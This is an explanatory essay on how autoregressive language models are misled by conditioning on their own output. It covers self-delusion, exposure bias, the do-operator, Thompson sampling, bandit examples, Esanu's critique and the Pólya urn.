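# How Sequence Models Are Misled by Their Own Output: Self-Delusion, Exposure Bias and Self-Conditioning

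## How a model comes to read its own output

A language model is a computer program that writes text in small pieces, reading all the text so far before it adds each one. Once the model has begun an answer, that text includes its own earlier output. Researchers have studied the errors this can cause under several names, including self-delusion, exposure bias and self-conditioning.

Douglas, Karwowski and colleagues (2024) give a simple example in *Limitations of Agents Simulated by Predictive Models*. Someone asks a model about a research paper. The model is uncertain who wrote it, so it picks a name at random, "Maxwell". At the next step, its input includes the statement that Maxwell is the author, and it writes the rest of the answer as though this were an established fact.

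Three explanations fit the case. The model may treat its own guess as evidence of who wrote the paper, as if it came from someone who knew (auto-suggestive delusion, or self-delusion for short). The text may now be unlike the model's training data, so that its predictions are worse (exposure bias). Or the model may be correctly predicting how a text that names Maxwell as the author continues, whoever the real author was (continuation).

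All three causes can affect the same answer, and the answer may look the same whichever is responsible. Distinguishing them matters because a remedy for one may not help with another. A model that predicted human text more accurately would make fewer stray errors, so it would have to predict from unfamiliar text less often. But *Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues, 2021), the DeepMind report behind the delusion explanation, argues that delusion persists however capable the model is and however much data it is trained on. If continuation is the cause, the prediction is not mistaken, and developers would have to train the model for something other than prediction.

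### Tokens and next-token prediction

The pieces are called tokens, and each can be a single character, part of a word, a whole word or a punctuation mark. OpenAI's help page *Understanding and counting tokens* puts the English average at about four characters, or three-quarters of a word. Many developers build the vocabulary of tokens by byte-pair encoding, which repeatedly replaces the most frequent pair of neighbouring symbols with one new symbol. *Large Language Models* (Baptista, Stuart and Tran, 2026) works through the string "abcababc". The most common pair is "ab", so it becomes "d" and the string shrinks to "dcddc". Then "dc" becomes "e", which leaves "ede". The string now has three symbols instead of eight, but the vocabulary has gained two. *Tokenizer Myths and Where To Find Them* (2026) gives vocabulary sizes of about 50,000 tokens for OpenAI's early model GPT-2 and 262,000 for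 Google's Gemma 3.

At each step the model does one thing. Given the text so far, the prefix, it assigns a probability to every token in the vocabulary as the one that comes next. The chain rule of probability turns these single steps into a probability for a whole text:

P(x₁, …, xₙ) = P(x₁) × P(x₂ | x₁) × … × P(xₙ | x₁, …, xₙ₋₁)

The upright bar means "given". Suppose either Maxwell or Lindqvist wrote the paper, and each name is one token. After "The author of the paper is", the model gives "Maxwell" a probability of 0.3 and "Lindqvist" 0.7. If it writes "Maxwell", it then gives a probability of 0.7 to a next sentence that places the author in Edinburgh. The probability that it writes "Maxwell" and then that sentence is 0.3 × 0.7, or 0.21.

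Because the chain rule holds for any sequence, writing one token at a time is no handicap in principle. Bachmann and Nagarajan (2024) explain in *The Pitfalls of Next-Token Prediction* that every distribution of texts has a next-token predictor that matches it exactly, and that drawing tokens from that predictor one by one is equivalent to drawing whole texts from the original distribution. A perfect predictor of human writing would therefore produce text statistically indistinguishable from human writing, though not necessarily true.

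### The loop

The software produces text in a loop called autoregressive generation. It samples a token, which means drawing one at random according to the model's probabilities, then appends the token to the prefix and runs the model again on the longer prefix. The loop stops when the software draws a token that marks the end of the text.

A setting called temperature controls how random the choice of token is. At temperature 1 the software uses the model's probabilities unchanged, so it writes "Maxwell" three times in ten. Lower temperatures favour the more probable tokens, so at 0.5 the share for "Maxwell" falls to about 16 percent. As the temperature approaches zero, the software always takes the most probable token, here "Lindqvist", which is called greedy decoding. This removes the randomness but not the model's uncertainty. The text does not record the probabilities, so a name with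 a probability of 0.7 looks the same as one with a probability of 0.999.

Baptista and colleagues stress that greedy decoding never changes a token after generating it, and the same is true of plain sampling. A model that has written "Maxwell" can add a sentence withdrawing the claim, but the claim remains in the input. Some methods look a little further ahead. Beam search, for instance, compares short runs of several tokens instead of single ones, but it also fixes its choice before continuing. This constraint comes from the autoregressive design, which dominates current practice but is not the only one. Baptista and colleagues also describe diffusion models, which generate a whole block of text together by gradually removing noise from it.

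### Training on other people's text

During training, the model predicts each token of an existing text from the true text before it, rather than from its own output. The developers then adjust the model's internal numbers, its parameters, to make the token that actually followed more probable. The usual penalty is the negative natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave to that token. The penalty is 0.69 for a probability of 0.5 and 4.6 for a probability of 0.01, so confident mistakes receive large penalties.

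Suppose the training text names Lindqvist, but the model put most of its probability on Maxwell. The model is penalized, and training continues from the true text, with "Lindqvist" in place, so the model never has to continue from "Maxwell". This method is called teacher forcing and goes back to Williams and Zipser (1989). In *Tight Sample Complexity of Transformers*, Yang, Srebro and Li (2026) note that training checks predictions on true prefixes, while testing runs the finished model on prefixes it generated. *Looking beyond the next token* (2025) traces exposure bias to this mismatch and says it can lead to a cascade of errors.

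Developers have good reasons to accept the mismatch. A thousand-token text supplies a thousand predictions to learn from, and the model doesn't have to generate anything during training. This makes very large training sets practical; Baptista and colleagues cite about 15 trillion tokens for Meta's Llama 3 models. Teacher forcing also has theoretical support. Yang and colleagues studied how many worked solutions a simplified version of the transformer, the network design behind most language models, needs to learn a task with many steps. They found that teacher forcing needs close to the minimum number for any method that learns from such solutions. Their guarantee assumes that some model in the class fits every recorded step perfectly, which is a strong assumption for ordinary prose.

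Developers turn the resulting predictor into an assistant through post-training. They first train it further on examples of the behaviour they want. They then apply reinforcement learning, in which the model writes complete answers and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. The scores come from a second model that approximates human preferences or, in subjects such as mathematics, from an automatic check of the answer.

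Baptista and colleagues point out that neither pretraining nor fine-tuning on examples requires the model to generate text, but reinforcement learning does. In the standard training sequence, reinforcement learning is therefore the first stage that gives a model feedback on how it continues its own text.

### Chains of thought

A chain of thought is text in which a model works through a problem before it gives the answer. At first, users obtained one by adding an instruction such as "Explain your answer" to the question. Reasoning models produce one by default. *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score* (2026) defines them as models trained by reinforcement learning to generate an internal chain of thought before the final answer. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) links the rise of such models, including OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek-R1, to the fact that computers can check many answers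 automatically.

Reasoning models read a great deal of their own output. OpenAI's developer guide *Reasoning models* gives a range of a few hundred to tens of thousands of reasoning tokens, depending on the problem. If the question is a paragraph long, the model may have written nearly all of the prefix by the time the answer starts, and a wrong step near the beginning stays in the input for everything after it. But the length also gives the model room to try an alternative or retract a step, which a one-line answer does not. It is not obvious in advance which effect is larger.

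According to OpenAI, the user's messages and the model's visible answers carry over from one turn of a conversation to the next, while the reasoning tokens are discarded. A wrong answer can therefore stay in the input after the reasoning that produced it, including any doubts, is gone.

### What a prefix reveals about things outside it

People who write about a paper usually know who wrote it, and that knowledge shapes what they write, whether or not they mention how they got it. A fact that influences the data without appearing in it is a latent variable. *Language Models as Agent Models* (Andreas, 2022) treats a writer's beliefs, desires and intentions as latent variables. It argues that language models can learn to represent them internally without labels in the training text, because these facts help predict what the writer will say next.

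Bayes' rule states how to infer a latent variable, written θ, from a text x:

P(θ | x) = P(x | θ) × P(θ) / P(x)

P(θ) is the probability of the hidden fact before reading the text, and P(θ | x), the posterior, is its probability afterwards. P(x | θ) is the probability of the text if the fact holds, and P(x) is the probability of the text overall.

In the example of the two candidate authors, a reader who has not yet read anything gives Maxwell a 25 percent chance of having written the paper and Lindqvist 75 percent. Writers who discuss the paper know who wrote it and name the right person nine times in ten. Their texts therefore name Maxwell correctly in 0.25 × 0.9 = 0.225 of cases and by mistake in 0.75 × 0.1 = 0.075, which adds up to 0.3, the probability that the model assigned above. A reader who comes across one sentence naming Maxwell should raise the chance that Maxwell wrote the paper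 from 25 percent to 0.225 / 0.3, or 75 percent.

The updated probability affects the next prediction. Suppose writers go on to mention Edinburgh nine times in ten if the author is really Maxwell, and one time in ten if it is Lindqvist. The correct forecast is the average of these two rates, weighted by the posterior probability of each author: 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.7. Without the sentence about Maxwell, the average would have been 0.3.

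Nobody programs this calculation into a language model. Ortega and colleagues note that developers do not know what all the latent variables are, so they train the model directly on the final prediction. A model that predicts well enough must still produce the 0.7. *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context* (2026) explains this for hidden Markov models, which move between unseen states and emit a token at each step. The best possible prediction for such a process comes from a probability distribution over the unseen states, updated after every token.

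In *Planting a Latent Variable in Natural-Looking Text*, Jerpelea (2026) tested whether trained models keep something like that distribution by hiding a variable in ordinary-looking prose. A language model wrote 400,000 short documents while Jerpelea nudged its internal activity in one of eight directions, staying with each for about 20 tokens on average before switching. Jerpelea then trained a small transformer from scratch on the documents alone. A linear formula applied to the small model's internal activity identified the active direction 57.7 percent of the time, compared with about 12.5 percent for guessing and 76.2 percent for an ideal Bayesian observer who knew the whole set-up. The formula matched the observer's full set of probabilities less closely, accounting for about half of their variation. This was one planted variable in one small model, but the model learned to track a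 hidden cause with next-token prediction as its only training signal.

A reader who sees "Maxwell" in someone else's sentence is right to raise the probability that Maxwell is the author from 25 to 75 percent, because the writer knew something about the paper. When the model has drawn "Maxwell" itself, with no information about this particular paper, the name is no evidence of authorship and the probability remains 25 percent. Causal theory marks this difference with the do-operator. A perfect predictor of the human texts would still follow the name with Edinburgh 70 percent of the time, as those texts do. The human writers in the example name the right author 90 percent of the time. The model draws names at the same overall rate but independently of the truth, so it is right in 60 percent of cases.

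## Why a model's own action is not evidence

Statisticians often simulate data from a model they have fitted. They do not treat the simulated data as new evidence, because it reflects only what was already in the model. Pedro Ortega and Daniel Braun built a theory of action on this point in two papers, circulated as preprints in 2008 and 2009 and published in 2010. In 2021 Ortega and colleagues applied the theory to sequence models, including language models.

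Ortega and Braun (2008), in *A Minimum Relative Entropy Principle for Learning and Acting*, describe a statistician who studies a series of numbers from some source. She observes x₁ and updates her beliefs about the source's unknown parameters, θ. She then draws a prediction, x₂, from her own model. So far she can simply ignore x₂ when she updates. But now she learns that the source is waiting for her number and will produce x₃ in response. She can no longer ignore x₂, because x₃ makes sense only in the light of it. The correct update is

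P(θ | x₁, do(x₂), x₃) ∝ P(θ) × P(x₁ | θ) × P(x₃ | x₁, x₂, θ)

The sign ∝ means "is proportional to", and dividing by the total over all values of θ gives the probabilities. Ordinary conditioning would also multiply by P(x₂ | x₁, θ), the probability that the source would have produced x₂ itself. She leaves this factor out because the source did not produce x₂. Her number, x₂, stays in the formula as context for x₃ but does not count as evidence about θ.

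### The prize and the frog

Ortega and colleagues reduce the problem to three variables. One of two boxes contains a prize and the other a frog, with equal probability. Θ is the number of the box with the prize, A is the number of the box that someone opens, and O is the result: 1 for the prize, −1 for the frog. An expert who knows where the prize is always opens the right box. The joint distribution, which gives the probability of every combination, is a product of three terms:

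P(θ, a, o) = P(θ) × P(a | θ) × P(o | θ, a)

P(θ) is ½ for each box. P(a | θ) is 1 if a = θ and 0 otherwise, because the expert never errs. P(o | θ, a) is 1 for the prize if a = θ and 1 for the frog if not. When the expert plays, only two combinations occur, each half the time. The expert either finds the prize in box 1 or finds it in box 2.

Suppose a model learns from records that list the expert's actions and results but not the location of the prize. Before the expert moves, the model gives each box a probability of ½. Once the expert has opened a box, the correct prediction is

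P(O = 1 | a) = Σ P(O = 1 | θ, a) × P(θ | a) = 1

where Σ adds up the cases θ = 1 and θ = 2. The expert's choice reveals where the prize is, so P(θ | a) is 1 for the box that the expert opened. As a forecast of the expert's results, this is perfect.

Now the model takes the expert's place. It draws a box from its own forecast, which amounts to tossing a coin, and box 1 comes up. If the software puts this choice into the same formula, the result is again that the prize is certain, as it would have been for box 2. The true chance is ½. The mistake is to apply the learned probabilities, which describe the expert's games exactly, to a choice that the expert did not make.

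Douglas and colleagues give an example of the same structure in stock trading. A trader who knows whether a stock is about to rise or fall always makes a profit. A model trained on the trader's orders and profits, but not on the trader's information, buys or sells at random and predicts a profit either way.

### Confounders and the do-operator

The location of the prize influences the expert's choice and, together with that choice, determines the result. A latent variable that influences both an action and its outcome is called a confounder. Because of this confounder, an observer can use the expert's action both to predict what happens next and to infer something about where the prize is. If a coin toss had picked the action, the observer could use it only for the prediction.

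The do-operator, part of the causal calculus that the computer scientist Judea Pearl developed, expresses this difference. To work out the effect of do(a), one removes whatever mechanism normally sets the action, fixes the action at a, and leaves every other mechanism as it was. In the example, this cuts the link from the prize's location to the choice of box. The choice then carries no information about the location, so P(θ | do(a)) = P(θ) = ½, and

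P(O = 1 | do(a)) = Σ P(O = 1 | θ, a) × P(θ) = 1 × ½ + 0 × ½ = ½

The difference is easiest to see in the beliefs about θ after the result is known. Conditioning on the action and intervening on it give, respectively:

P(θ | a, o) ∝ P(θ) × P(a | θ) × P(o | θ, a)

P(θ | do(a), o) ∝ P(θ) × P(o | θ, a)

The intervention deletes only the term P(a | θ), the probability that an expert who knew θ would have acted this way. The survey *Causal Machine Learning* (2022) traces self-delusion to the same term. The action still appears in P(o | θ, a), so the model can learn from the action's consequences.

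Suppose the model opens box 1 and finds the frog. If it treats its choice of box as an intervention, it can conclude that the prize is in box 2. Conditioning on the choice gives no answer, because an expert who opens box 1 never finds a frog. Every product on the right-hand side is therefore zero, and Bayes' rule would require dividing zero by zero. A trained network would still output some prediction at this point, but nothing in its training data determines what it should be.

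Applying the do-operator also requires information that the joint distribution does not contain. Suppose instead that someone picks a box first, and an assistant then hides the prize in it. The three variables have the same joint distribution as before, but opening box 1 now determines where the prize is, so P(O = 1 | do(a)) is 1. Even with complete records of all three variables, nobody could tell which of the two cases produced them. Somebody therefore has to supply the causal order, because training a model to predict the next token does not.

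Ortega and colleagues point to a parallel in the brain. When the motor system issues a command, it also sends a copy to the sensory system, which can then discount the sensations the movement causes. Neuroscientists have proposed that this is why people cannot tickle themselves.

### Acting many times in a row

Most engineers who design controllers never meet this problem. In control theory and reinforcement learning, something outside the model usually chooses the action, and the model only describes what would follow from each possible action. The action is then not a random variable inside the model, so there is no P(a | θ) to multiply in by mistake. The problem arises when one model predicts both the actions and their consequences, as a language model does when it predicts every token of a conversation.

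Ortega and Braun came to this idea through a problem in adaptive control. A designer has a good controller for each of several possible environments but does not know which environment the machine will face. The obvious solution is a Bayesian mixture, which weights each controller by the current probability of its environment. The designer must then decide what should change those probabilities.

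*A Bayesian Rule for Adaptive Control based on Causal Interventions* (Ortega and Braun, 2009) uses a small simulation to compare a mixture of controllers that treats its own outputs as evidence with one that treats them as interventions. In the first of two possible worlds, the right controller outputs 0 nine times in ten, and the environment returns 0 six times in ten. In the second world, 0 and 1 are swapped. If the mixture counts its own output as evidence, a single 1 favours the second world by nine to one. A 0 from the environment favours the first world by only 1.5 to one, so it takes six of them to outweigh that one output. Over 1,000 simulated runs, the mixture that learned from its own outputs sometimes settled on the wrong controller, while the mixture that treated them as interventions always settled on the right one.

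For a sequence of actions and observations, the corrected rule is to draw the next action from

P(Aₜ₊₁ | do(a₁, …, aₜ), o₁, …, oₜ)

Past actions enter as interventions and past observations as ordinary evidence. If θ stays fixed throughout, this expands into two parts:

P(Aₜ₊₁ | do(a₁, …, aₜ), o₁, …, oₜ) = Σ P(Aₜ₊₁ | θ, a₁, …, aₜ, o₁, …, oₜ) × P(θ | do(a₁, …, aₜ), o₁, …, oₜ)

The first part is what an expert who knew θ would do next. The second is the current probability of θ. It starts at P(θ) and is multiplied at each step by the probability of the latest observation, but never by the probability of an action.

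A sum of this kind can be hard to compute, but drawing an action from it is simple. The agent draws a value of θ at random according to its current probability, then does what the expert would do if that value were the true one. This is Thompson sampling, a standard method for choosing under uncertainty. It explores because it sometimes draws an unlikely hypothesis, and it stops exploring as the observations rule hypotheses out. Ortega and Braun called their version the Bayesian control rule. The project page *Bayesian Control Rule* notes that the 2010 journal paper never mentions Thompson sampling because, as far as its author knows, the name came into use only in 2011. Ortega and Braun adopted the name in *Generalized Thompson sampling for sequential decision-making and causal inference* (2013).

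The rule converges on the behaviour of the right expert under two conditions. First, the evidence for each hypothesis must stay within a limited distance of its average, so that a run of bad luck cannot mislead the machine permanently. Second, if two hypotheses make the same predictions as long as the machine follows the best policy for one of them, that policy must be best for the other too.

Treating actions as interventions removes a false inference, but it does not make behaviour optimal, and the rule may still learn slowly. Ortega and Braun describe two environments, one that gives a reward only after k consecutive uses of action A and another that requires k consecutive uses of action B. Until a reward arrives, the observations don't show which environment the rule is in, so it picks A or B at random at every step. It needs about 2ᵏ steps to produce the right run by chance. For k =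 20 that is about a million steps, while an ideal planner would know which environment it was in after trying A twenty times in a row. An imitator that conditioned on its own actions would keep repeating whichever action it picked first, which would be the right one half the time.

### A slot machine with five arms

The prize-or-frog problem has a perfect expert and no noise in its results. Ortega and colleagues relax both assumptions with a multi-armed bandit, a slot machine with several levers, or arms, that pay out at different rates. Theirs has five arms. One, chosen at random, pays a reward with probability 0.75, and the others each pay with probability 0.25. The expert knows which arm is best and pulls it with probability 0.6, and pulls each of the other four with probability 0.1. The model has learned all these probabilities but does not see which arm is best.

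Suppose the model pulls arm 3 first and gets nothing. We can compare the odds that arm 3 is the best arm rather than some other arm, say arm 4. An expert is six times as likely to pull arm 3 if arm 3 is the best (0.6 against 0.1), but the pull is only a third as likely to fail (0.25 against 0.75). Conditioning on the pull as well as the failure multiplies the odds by both factors, which doubles them. Treating the pull as an intervention multiplies them by only the second factor, which cuts them to a third.

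| Result of the pull | Change in the arm's odds if the pull counts as evidence | Change if the pull is an intervention |
|---|---|---|
| No reward | 6 × ⅓ = 2 | ⅓ |
| Reward | 6 × 3 = 18 | 3 |

A failed pull therefore doubles the odds that the failed arm is the best one. For arm 3, the probability of being best rises from 20 percent to 33 percent, when it should fall to about 8 percent. The chance that the model pulls it again rises from 20 percent to 27 percent, when it should fall to 14 percent. Five failures in a row multiply the odds that the arm is best by 32 under conditioning, but divide them by 243 under intervention.

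With these numbers, pulling an arm always raises the odds that it is the good one, by a factor of 2 after a loss and 18 after a win. Only pulling another arm can lower them. When a person who knows the machine pulls arm 3 and loses, an observer is right to conclude that arm 3 is more likely than before to be the good one. But if a model picked arm 3 at random and reasons the same way, it wrongly counts each of its early choices as evidence for the arm it chose.

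Ortega and colleagues show three runs of twenty pulls for each method, with arm 1 as the best arm. When the model conditioned on its own pulls, it pulled arm 3 nineteen times in one run, never tried arm 1, and collected five rewards. In another run, it switched between arms 2 and 1 for five pulls and then happened to settle on arm 1. In the third, it pulled arm 2 fourteen times and arm 1 only once. When the model treated its pulls as interventions, it tried more arms early on and was mostly pulling arm 1 by the end of all three runs. In the slowest run, it first pulled arm 1 on the eleventh pull but chose it for each of the last five.

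The printed runs show the direction of the effect better than its size. With the stated probabilities, the model can never give an arm more than a 0.6 chance, because that is the rate of the expert it imitates. Eighteen consecutive pulls of arm 3, as in the first run, should therefore occur at most about once in ten thousand attempts. Either the simulation differed from its description or these runs are very unusual.

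*Deconfounding Imitation Learning with Variational Inference* (Vuorio, de Haan and colleagues, 2022) independently supports the general pattern, using the same bandit and probabilities. The conditioning imitator chose its first arm uniformly at random and then tended to repeat it, while the intervening imitator gradually moved towards the expert's behaviour.

### Words as actions

In a conversation with a language model, the user's tokens are observations and the model's tokens are actions. Ortega and colleagues consider a text of four words. The user supplies the first and third words, and the model supplies the second and has to predict the fourth. The latent variable θ is anything that human writers had access to and the model does not, such as a fact, an intention or a mood. As in the statistician's update, the calculation of the correct belief about θ before the fourth word includes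 the probability of the user's two words and leaves out the probability of the model's own word.

In the example of the disputed paper, Maxwell's chance of authorship stays at 25 percent if the model doesn't condition on its own word, and rises to 75 percent if it does. The delusion also occurs when the model picks the likelier author. With greedy decoding, it would write "Lindqvist", who has a 75 percent chance of being the author, and conditioning on that name would raise the probability to 0.675 / 0.7, or 96 percent. The guess is sensible, but the only basis for the added confidence is that the model made it. A test that looked only for wrong first guesses would miss this case.

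Self-delusion can grow especially easily during a long answer, because the model receives no observations while it writes. In the bandit, every pull brings a reward or a failure, so real evidence arrives as fast as false evidence. Suppose a model writes ten sentences without interruption. If it treats its own words as interventions, its beliefs about θ should be the same after the tenth sentence as at the end of the prompt. If it conditions on them instead, its beliefs shift with every token that an informed writer would have chosen differently depending on θ. A user's reply or a search tool's output would be an observation and could correct those beliefs.

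This reasoning assumes an ideal predictor that has already extracted everything the prompt implies about θ. Real models have limited computation at each step, so writing out an intermediate result may give a model something it could not have used before, even though the result adds no new information about the outside world. For example, a model that works out that the product of 17 and 24 is 408 can use that result in later steps, but a random guess of "Maxwell" gives it no information.

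Ortega and colleagues open their report with an imagined exchange in which a fast-food assistant says cheeseburgers are on the menu, accepts the customer's correction that the menu is tacos, and goes back to cheeseburgers when the customer asks again. They attribute this to software that put the assistant's own sentences into the context as ordinary evidence. The example is weak because the customer's corrections are in the context too, and a good predictor should give them a lot of weight. The report contains no experiment on a language model, so its case for delusion in language models depends on the argument and the analogy with the bandit.

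The report also considers what happens if a model's output ends up on the web and developers train a later model on it. The later model would learn the earlier one's guesses as though people had written them. False evidence in a conversation disappears when the conversation ends, but in a training set it remains, with nothing to show that it didn't come from an informed writer.

If the problem is that the model applies ordinary conditioning to its own tokens, an obvious fix is to train it not to. Ortega and colleagues propose a way to do this when an expert is available to show what they would have done after each of the model's actions. They leave open how to do it from recorded text alone.

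### When the delusion fades

The argument needs a latent variable that influenced both what the expert did and what followed, and that the model cannot see. If the model does see it, conditioning and intervention agree. In the prize-or-frog problem, a model that knows the prize is in box 1 predicts the same result for opening box 1 whether the expert or the model opens it:

P(o | θ, a) = P(o | θ, do(a))

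The action can't reveal anything about θ, because θ is already known. Ortega and colleagues add that many practical tasks come close to this condition, since the observations alone identify the task well enough. For example, pasting the paper's title page into the prompt removes the uncertainty between Maxwell and Lindqvist. The model will then almost always write the right name, and it makes no difference whether it counts that name as evidence.

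Vuorio and colleagues point out that, between full knowledge and none, conditioning does little harm when most of the information about θ comes from the environment's responses, and a lot when most of it comes from the expert's choices. They expect large delusions where the expert is consistent and the environment is noisy, or where θ always affects the expert's behaviour but affects the environment only in certain places.

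The better the experts in the training data, the more a model is misled by treating its own actions as theirs. In the bandit, an expert's pull multiplies the odds that an arm is best by 6, while a failure divides them by only 3, so the model doubles an arm's odds after a failed pull. If the expert were less reliable, choosing the best arm one time in three and each of the others one time in six, a pull would multiply the odds by only 2, and a failed pull would multiply them by ⅔. The model would then correctly lower the arm's odds after a failure, but by too little, because the correct factor is ⅓.

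Vuorio and colleagues also describe a case in which the environment is slow to respond. Human drivers who have heard the forecast slow down for ice even where they can't see it. A self-driving car that learned from them but doesn't get the forecast may start at normal speed, then infer from its own speed that the road is free of ice. Most of the time, it observes nothing that contradicts this. A skid would be a very informative observation, but it would come too late to be useful.

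Researchers in imitation learning, which trains machines on demonstrations, call a similar problem causal confusion. In the usual example, a driving model's input shows both the road and a dashboard light that comes on whenever the driver brakes. Because the light predicts that the driver will still be braking a moment later, the model may learn to brake when the light is on instead of when there is an obstacle. Vuorio and colleagues distinguish this from delusion because the standard analysis of causal confusion assumes that the model's input covers the whole situation and that the model relies on the wrong part of it. *Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees* (2026) brings the two together by treating the hazard on the road as a hidden cause of both the braking and the light. On either view, the remedy for causal confusion is to find the right cue among those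 available, whereas no available cue would help in the prize-or-frog problem.

### Choosing a goal is also an action

Some systems plan by conditioning on success. A model is trained on records of actions and final outcomes, then given the desired outcome and used to predict the actions that led to it. Ortega and colleagues warn that this can produce a delusion before the system has acted, because choosing a goal is an intervention, but conditioning on it treats the chosen goal as evidence about the world.

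In the icy road example, suppose that half of all days are icy, and that drivers who know the conditions arrive on time on 90 percent of dry days and 30 percent of icy ones. Of the punctual journeys in the records, 0.45 / 0.6, or 75 percent, took place on dry days. A model told to produce a punctual journey will therefore drive as if the road were probably dry. But the correct probability is still 50 percent, because asking for a punctual journey does not change the road conditions.

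Douglas and colleagues found a related failure, which they call predictor-policy incoherence, that does not require a hidden fact about the world. In their example, a player chooses a diamond or a heart in each of three rounds. A player who opens with a diamond wins if the next two choices are also diamonds and loses otherwise. A player who opens with a heart wins half the time, whatever they choose afterwards. The training data come from players who choose at random, so only a quarter of the games that open with a diamond are wins. Two thirds of the winning games therefore open with a heart, so a model conditioned on winning opens with a heart two thirds of the time.

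That is a poor choice, because if the model opened with a diamond, conditioning on winning would make it choose diamonds in both remaining rounds. The model chooses its first move as if the random players would make the later ones, but it will make them itself. The confounder in this game is the skill of whoever makes the later moves, whereas in the prize-or-frog problem it is the state of the world when the expert acted.

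### Esanu's philosophical reading

In *Scrutinizing the foundations*, the philosopher Andreea Esanu (2024) objects that writers on language models usually equate auto-suggestive delusion with exposure bias. Esanu argues that exposure bias explains little about the nature of the resulting errors, but that confounding does explain it, because the model treats its own action as an observation. Vuorio and colleagues also distinguish the two, noting that the accumulation of errors familiar from imitation learning occurs even without a latent confounder.

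Esanu connects the delusion with Ludwig Wittgenstein's discussion of what it means to follow a rule. Someone who copies a chef's movements is not yet cooking the chef's dish, because they don't know what the movements are for or how the result should taste. In Esanu's main example, an expert calls the fire brigade when there is a fire, and the fire goes out. A model trained on the calls and the outcomes learns that calling puts out fires. It may then call when nothing is burning and predict success. It lacks the expert's reason for calling, which is the confounder in the causal diagram. Ortega and colleagues similarly summarize their own result as "imitation requires knowing the reasons behind actions".

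Other parts of the essay are less convincing. Esanu holds that training with human feedback reduces exposure bias without dealing with the confounding, while Douglas and colleagues argue that training a model on its own output can remove the delusion as well. Esanu also lists teacher forcing as a possible remedy, but it trains the model only on text that other people wrote, so it teaches the inference that goes wrong when the model writes the text itself. Finally, Esanu claims that a remedy requires a recurrent network, which carries a memory from one step to the next. But Ortega and colleagues, whose report the essay draws on, say that a single predictor that reads the whole past, such as a transformer, would also work.

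The essay suggests that language models may drift into solipsism, growing more detached from the world, and develop a language that is private in the weak sense of departing systematically from human usage. Esanu accepts Wittgenstein's conclusion that a fully private language is impossible. The causal argument supports the weaker claim only in part. It implies unjustified confidence within a single text, which informative observations can correct. The drift would build up over time only if developers kept training models on earlier models' output without adding enough new evidence from outside.

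## Why next-token training favours continuing a line once begun

People usually write things that fit what they have already written. An author who calls a detective Ruth on the first page of a story still calls her Ruth on the tenth. A model that predicts stories well will therefore keep the name, whether a person or the model chose it. There is no hidden fact about Ruth for the model to get wrong, so a model can keep to an early guess even without a false belief about the world.

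### One author out of three

Another example is a paper with three possible authors. The prompt leaves a 40 percent chance that Maxwell wrote it, 35 percent that Lindqvist did and 25 percent that Okafor did. To keep the arithmetic simple, we assume that people who write about the paper always name the right author, and that their next sentence agrees with that name 98 percent of the time and disagrees by mistake the other 2 percent.

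A perfect predictor of these texts gives the three names probabilities of 0.40, 0.35 and 0.25. Suppose the software draws "Maxwell". The predictor now gives a probability of 0.98 to a next sentence that treats Maxwell as the author, although a "Maxwell" drawn this way is right only 40 percent of the time.

By the chain rule, the model writes "Maxwell" and then an agreeing sentence with probability 0.40 × 0.98, or 0.392. People do so equally often, because they name Maxwell in 40 percent of texts and stay consistent in 98 percent of those. The same holds for the other two names, so the model's texts are a correct sample of human writing.

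| Name in the text | Share of all texts (human or model) | Share with that name and an agreeing next sentence | How often the name is right when a person wrote it | How often it is right when the model wrote it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maxwell | 40% | 39.2% | 100% | 40% |
| Lindqvist | 35% | 34.3% | 100% | 35% |
| Okafor | 25% | 24.5% | 100% | 25% |

Across all its texts, the model names the right author 0.40² + 0.35² + 0.25² = 34.5 percent of the time. Nobody could discover this by comparing its texts with human ones, which is the only comparison next-token training makes.

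Training would also penalize the model if, after "Maxwell", it gave an agreeing sentence a probability of only 0.40 to reflect its real uncertainty. Its average training penalty on human texts would be 0.91 instead of 0.10. When generating its own text, it would contradict "Maxwell" 60 percent of the time, compared with 2 percent for people.

Training on finished writing probably strengthens a model's tendency to continue a line once begun. Authors usually delete mistakes they notice in a draft, so the published text contains fewer retractions than they made while writing.

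### The Pólya urn

Commitment can also build up gradually. Imagine a predictor of yes-or-no sequences, each of which comes from a coin with an unknown bias. If every bias is equally likely at the start, the best prediction is Laplace's rule:

P(next is yes) = (k + 1) / (n + 2)

where k is the number of yeses among the n answers so far. Before any answers, the probability is 1/2. Now let the predictor draw its own answers and read them back. If the first draw is a yes, the probability rises to 2/3, and after a second yes it is 3/4. No information has arrived from outside.

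Mathematicians know this process as the Pólya urn. An urn starts with one black ball and one red ball. At each step someone draws a ball at random, then puts it back together with another of the same colour. The textbook *Finite Markov chains and Monte-Carlo Methods* (2025) proves that the count of black balls drawn behaves exactly like the count of heads from a coin whose bias was itself chosen at random. Any sequence with k black draws and n − k red ones has the same probability, whatever the order:

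k! (n − k)! / (n + 1)!

Every possible number of blacks is therefore equally likely. After ten draws, the chance of ten blacks is 1 in 11, the same as the chance of five. A fair coin has a 1 in 1,024 chance of landing heads ten times in a row.

As a run gets longer, the share of black balls settles at a value that is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. In the textbook's simulations, the share changed little after about the first hundred draws. The early draws matter most. If the first ball drawn is black, three runs in four end with more black balls than white, whereas the hundredth draw moves the share by less than one percentage point.

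Averaged over many runs, however, the share stays at 1/2. This is an example of the martingale property, which says that the expected value of the next probability equals the present one:

E[pₙ₊₁ | pₙ] = pₙ

For instance, a probability of 2/3 rises to 3/4 two times in three and falls to 1/2 one time in three, so it stays at 2/3 on average.

The predictions settle at the coin's bias if a real coin produced the answers, but at a value that depends on the luck of the early draws if the predictor drew the answers itself. A predictor that treated its own answers as interventions would stay at 1/2.

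A predictor can therefore satisfy the martingale property and still suffer from self-delusion. The urn satisfies it exactly, yet most runs end far from 1/2 without any outside evidence. A language model that violates the property has the further fault that reading its own output shifts its predictions even on average.

### Tests on language models

In *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?*, Falck, Wang and Holmes (2024) tested several models for this fault, including Llama 2, Mistral and GPT-4. In one experiment, they showed each model 50 coin flips and had it generate either 25 or 100 more. Most models' averages stayed within the range expected of a Bayesian predictor on the shorter runs, with GPT-4 the main exception, but more of them fell outside it on the longer runs. Most models also failed a version of the test that used numbers drawn from a bell curve.

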